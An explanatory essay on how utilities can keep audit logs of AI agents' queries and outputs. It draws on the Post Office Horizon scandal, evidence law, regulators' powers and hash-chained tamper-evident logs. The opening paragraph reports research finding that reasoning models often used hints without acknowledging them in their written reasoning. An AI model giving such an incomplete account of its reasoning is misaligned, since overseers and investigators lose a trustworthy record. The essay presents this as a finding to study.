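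Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives investigators a record from the time of the event. That record can be incomplete too. When Anthropic researchers put hints into questions in 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in only 25% of the cases where it used them, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, and later ones may do better. Investigators can still use the written reasoning as a lead. If the model writes that it excluded old readings, they can check the query log to see whether those readings were excluded.

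### What utilities keep now

In October 2026 an expert told Wilden that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards which data an AI system had used, what it had done with them and why. This is one expert's impression rather than a count, and anyone who sells audit software or advice would have a reason to give it. An article in Utility Dive makes the same point about AI tools that screen security alerts. If a monitoring system flags 10,000 events a day and the AI tool passes on 500, the article argues, most utilities couldn't explain why the tool dismissed the other 9,500.

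The same problem would arise with CAISO's Genie if it picked three procedures out of hundreds and staff later found it had missed the important one. A log of the three chosen procedures wouldn't show whether Genie had ranked the important one fourth or never searched the folder it was in. The log has to include the search and at least the highest-ranked results the agent rejected.

*Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* (Geller, 2026) reports that three-quarters of organisations admit they don't fully oversee what agents and other AI tools do with their user accounts. The figure appears to come from Netwrix, which sells security software. If a water company's agent shares an account with its engineers, the database log can't show whether the agent or a person requested the nine levels.

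There is no great technical obstacle to keeping better records. The Greek prototype already logs which results went into each answer. Bilal and colleagues propose treating the trace of an agent's queries and tool use as one of its outputs, and setting audit requirements for every level of autonomy, starting with agents that only read. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) calls recording where data came from an important prerequisite for trusting AI, and expects utilities to need a new approach to managing data. Walton reported that New York has ordered filings from its utilities, which may give a clearer picture of practice there.

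The law doesn't yet require much record-keeping. Once the EU's postponed rules for high-risk AI take effect, deployers will have to keep a system's logs for at least six months, according to ComplexDiscovery, a legal technology publication. But someone injured by a defective product in the EU generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, so a company that kept logs only for the minimum period could have deleted them before the claim arrived.

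### The Post Office and Horizon

For years, the British Post Office prosecuted sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches, based on computer records that they had no practical way to check. From 1999 they had to keep their accounts on Fujitsu's Horizon system. When Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office told the sub-postmaster to make up the difference and often prosecuted them for theft or false accounting. The BBC puts the number of people wrongly accused at more than 900. Seema Misra was pregnant when a court jailed her in 2010 for stealing about £74,000, and the Court of Appeal later quashed her conviction.

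The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, a public inquiry led by retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports its finding that people at the Post Office should have known Horizon was faulty but "maintained the fiction that its data was ...". The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes the human impact as "disastrous". Some people had to repay small sums and others went to prison.

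Fujitsu kept a detailed audit file of branch transactions, but the Post Office had to request extracts, and their contract limited how many it could have each year without paying extra. In many prosecutions the Post Office never obtained the extract for the branch. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely. A complete log is therefore little help to an accused person if they can't get a copy or if the supplier can alter the data without leaving a trace.

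Until 2000, a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer document had to show that "at all material times the computer was operating properly", or that any fault hadn't affected the document. Parliament repealed that rule, which made faulty computer evidence harder to challenge. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the accused produces evidence of a fault, the burden moves back to the party relying on the computer.

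Few sub-postmasters could get that far, because they weren't IT experts and lacked the forensic accounting skills to find a fault, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains. They needed Fujitsu's error records to challenge the presumption, but had trouble persuading a court that the records mattered unless they had already challenged it successfully. Computer Weekly, which first reported the scandal, has found that the Post Office supported the change in the law.

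Software experts had disputed the presumption before the inquiry began its hearings. The Institute of Advanced Legal Studies' *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) argues that the Law Commission, which had recommended the change, produced no evidence that computers are reliable. The experts proposed that any party relying on software first disclose its known errors, changes and audits. If these disclosures raised doubts, the party would have to prove that the particular document was reliable.

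The government asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. The ministry was considering reform only for evidence that software generates, including with AI, and not for evidence that a device captures, such as a breathalyser readout. A reservoir's measured level would therefore probably stay under the old presumption, while an average calculated by an agent would fall under any new rule. This distinction seems to put too much trust in sensors, given how Texas City's level transmitter behaved. The ministry was also worried that requiring proof for every device would slow trials, according to the Law Society Gazette's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. On its page about the review, the ministry announces no change to the rule and still promises a summary of responses "in due course".

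The presumption applies to criminal trials in England and Wales, but most disputes over a bad reservoir report would go to a regulator, a civil court or a disciplinary hearing. The operator could still end up in the same position as a sub-postmaster. Suppose the company's log shows the line "Three reservoirs are not reporting", but the operator is sure the line never appeared on screen. If the company presumes that the log is right, the operator has to find a display fault in someone else's software. Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, adds that electronic evidence often depends on several layers, so a fault in one can undermine the next. An agent adds at least one more layer where a fault could occur.

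Reconstructing what happened long afterwards also takes a lot of work and time. By July 2025 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) had held 226 days of hearings, heard from 298 witnesses and disclosed nearly 2.3 million pages of documents to its main participants. A year later, only the first volume of its final report, on human impact and compensation, was on the inquiry's website.

### Who can demand a supplier's records

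An investigator who wants the integrator's query log may have to force the integrator to hand it over. In the United States, who can do this depends on what failed. FERC can subpoena witnesses and documents in an investigation of the electricity grid, including from companies it doesn't regulate. NERC can demand records from the grid companies on its register, which doesn't normally include software suppliers. The National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena records after a serious pipeline accident, and the Chemical Safety Board can do so after an accident like the one at Texas City.

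Even a clear legal power can take years to enforce. After an oil rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the rig's owner, Transocean, resisted the Chemical Safety Board's subpoenas, and a federal appeals court did not uphold them until 2014. A supplier usually has to preserve its records once it expects a lawsuit, but it may not learn for months that its agent contributed to a water outage, and its routine deletions will continue until then.

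Water again has the weakest arrangements. No national body investigates every serious failure of an American water system. State agencies and the Environmental Protection Agency can demand records from water suppliers, but their ordinary inspection powers are aimed at those suppliers, not the firms that write their software. British safety inspectors can require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and produce documents, though this is hard to enforce against a model developer abroad. Injured residents may be able to get records through a lawsuit, and the EU's new product liability rules make that easier.

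A water company can avoid much of this by writing access to logs and old models into its contract with the integrator. The contract could require the integrator to store the logs on the water company's servers, keep them for a set number of years, and give the regulator and any accused employee a copy on request. It could also require notice before a model is replaced and access to the old version for testing. If the model developer won't keep the old version running, the integrator should save its test results before switching.

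### Which failures companies have to report

Investigators can look for a pattern across utilities only if someone tells them about the individual cases. California's law on the most powerful AI models, in force since January 2026, requires their developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The requirement covers events such as death or injury caused by a loss of control over a model, but it wouldn't cover a model leaving out a count of reservoirs.

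The EU's AI Act will require the provider of a high-risk system to report a serious incident within 15 days at most, and within two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. A night without water in part of a town is serious but not irreversible, so the provider might have to report it only if somebody became seriously ill or there was serious damage to property or the environment. Like the logging duties, the reporting duty will matter for infrastructure only once the high-risk rules begin to apply.

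Older infrastructure rules also miss most such cases. American grid companies must report a complete loss of monitoring or control at a control centre that lasts 30 minutes. That rule doesn't cover an agent that drops a quarter of its readings while every screen stays on. Voluntary collections such as the AI Incident Database rely heavily on news coverage, and journalists are unlikely to hear about a bad average that an operator caught in time. Reports of these near misses would be the most useful ones for a supplier with 500 customers, because they reveal the fault before anyone loses water.

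### The cost and risk of keeping everything

Storage is a small part of the cost of full logging, which utilities object is expensive. If each hourly report needs 100 kilobytes for its readings, queries, instructions and text, a year of reports takes up less than a gigabyte. Checks on 500 outage requests a night, at 100 kilobytes each, would take about 18 gigabytes a year. An ordinary laptop could hold several years of either. The larger costs are the engineers who connect the logs of several suppliers and the staff who test whether anyone can reconstruct a report from them. A company could run that test once a quarter on an old report picked at random.

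The security objection is stronger. An attacker could use a complete log to learn where the reservoirs are, which radio links fail and when the control room is busiest. Sending copies to a regulator and several suppliers creates more places it could leak from. Suppliers also regard their instructions to the model as trade secrets.

The company can keep the log itself and still prove later that nobody has altered it. Software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each record, and changing one digit of the record changes the code. If each code also depends on the previous one,

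hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, rₙ),

where rₙ is the latest record and H is the hash function, then altering an old record changes every code after it. The company sends the latest code to the regulator each night. The code reveals practically nothing about the reservoirs, but after an accident the regulator can check the whole log against it. This would have made it much harder to change old Horizon accounts unnoticed. It can't show that a record was accurate when the software first wrote it, so investigators would still need SCADA's own copy of the levels.

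Operators may have the best reason to object to an activity log, because it can clear them of blame but also records how they spend every minute of a shift. A manager could use it to discipline someone for reading reports too quickly on a quiet night. Cockpit voice recorders raised a similar conflict in aviation. American law generally bars the National Transportation Safety Board from releasing the recordings to the public, though its investigators can listen to them. A utility could likewise agree with its staff to open the log only after an incident, and to give the operator a copy at the same time as the managers.
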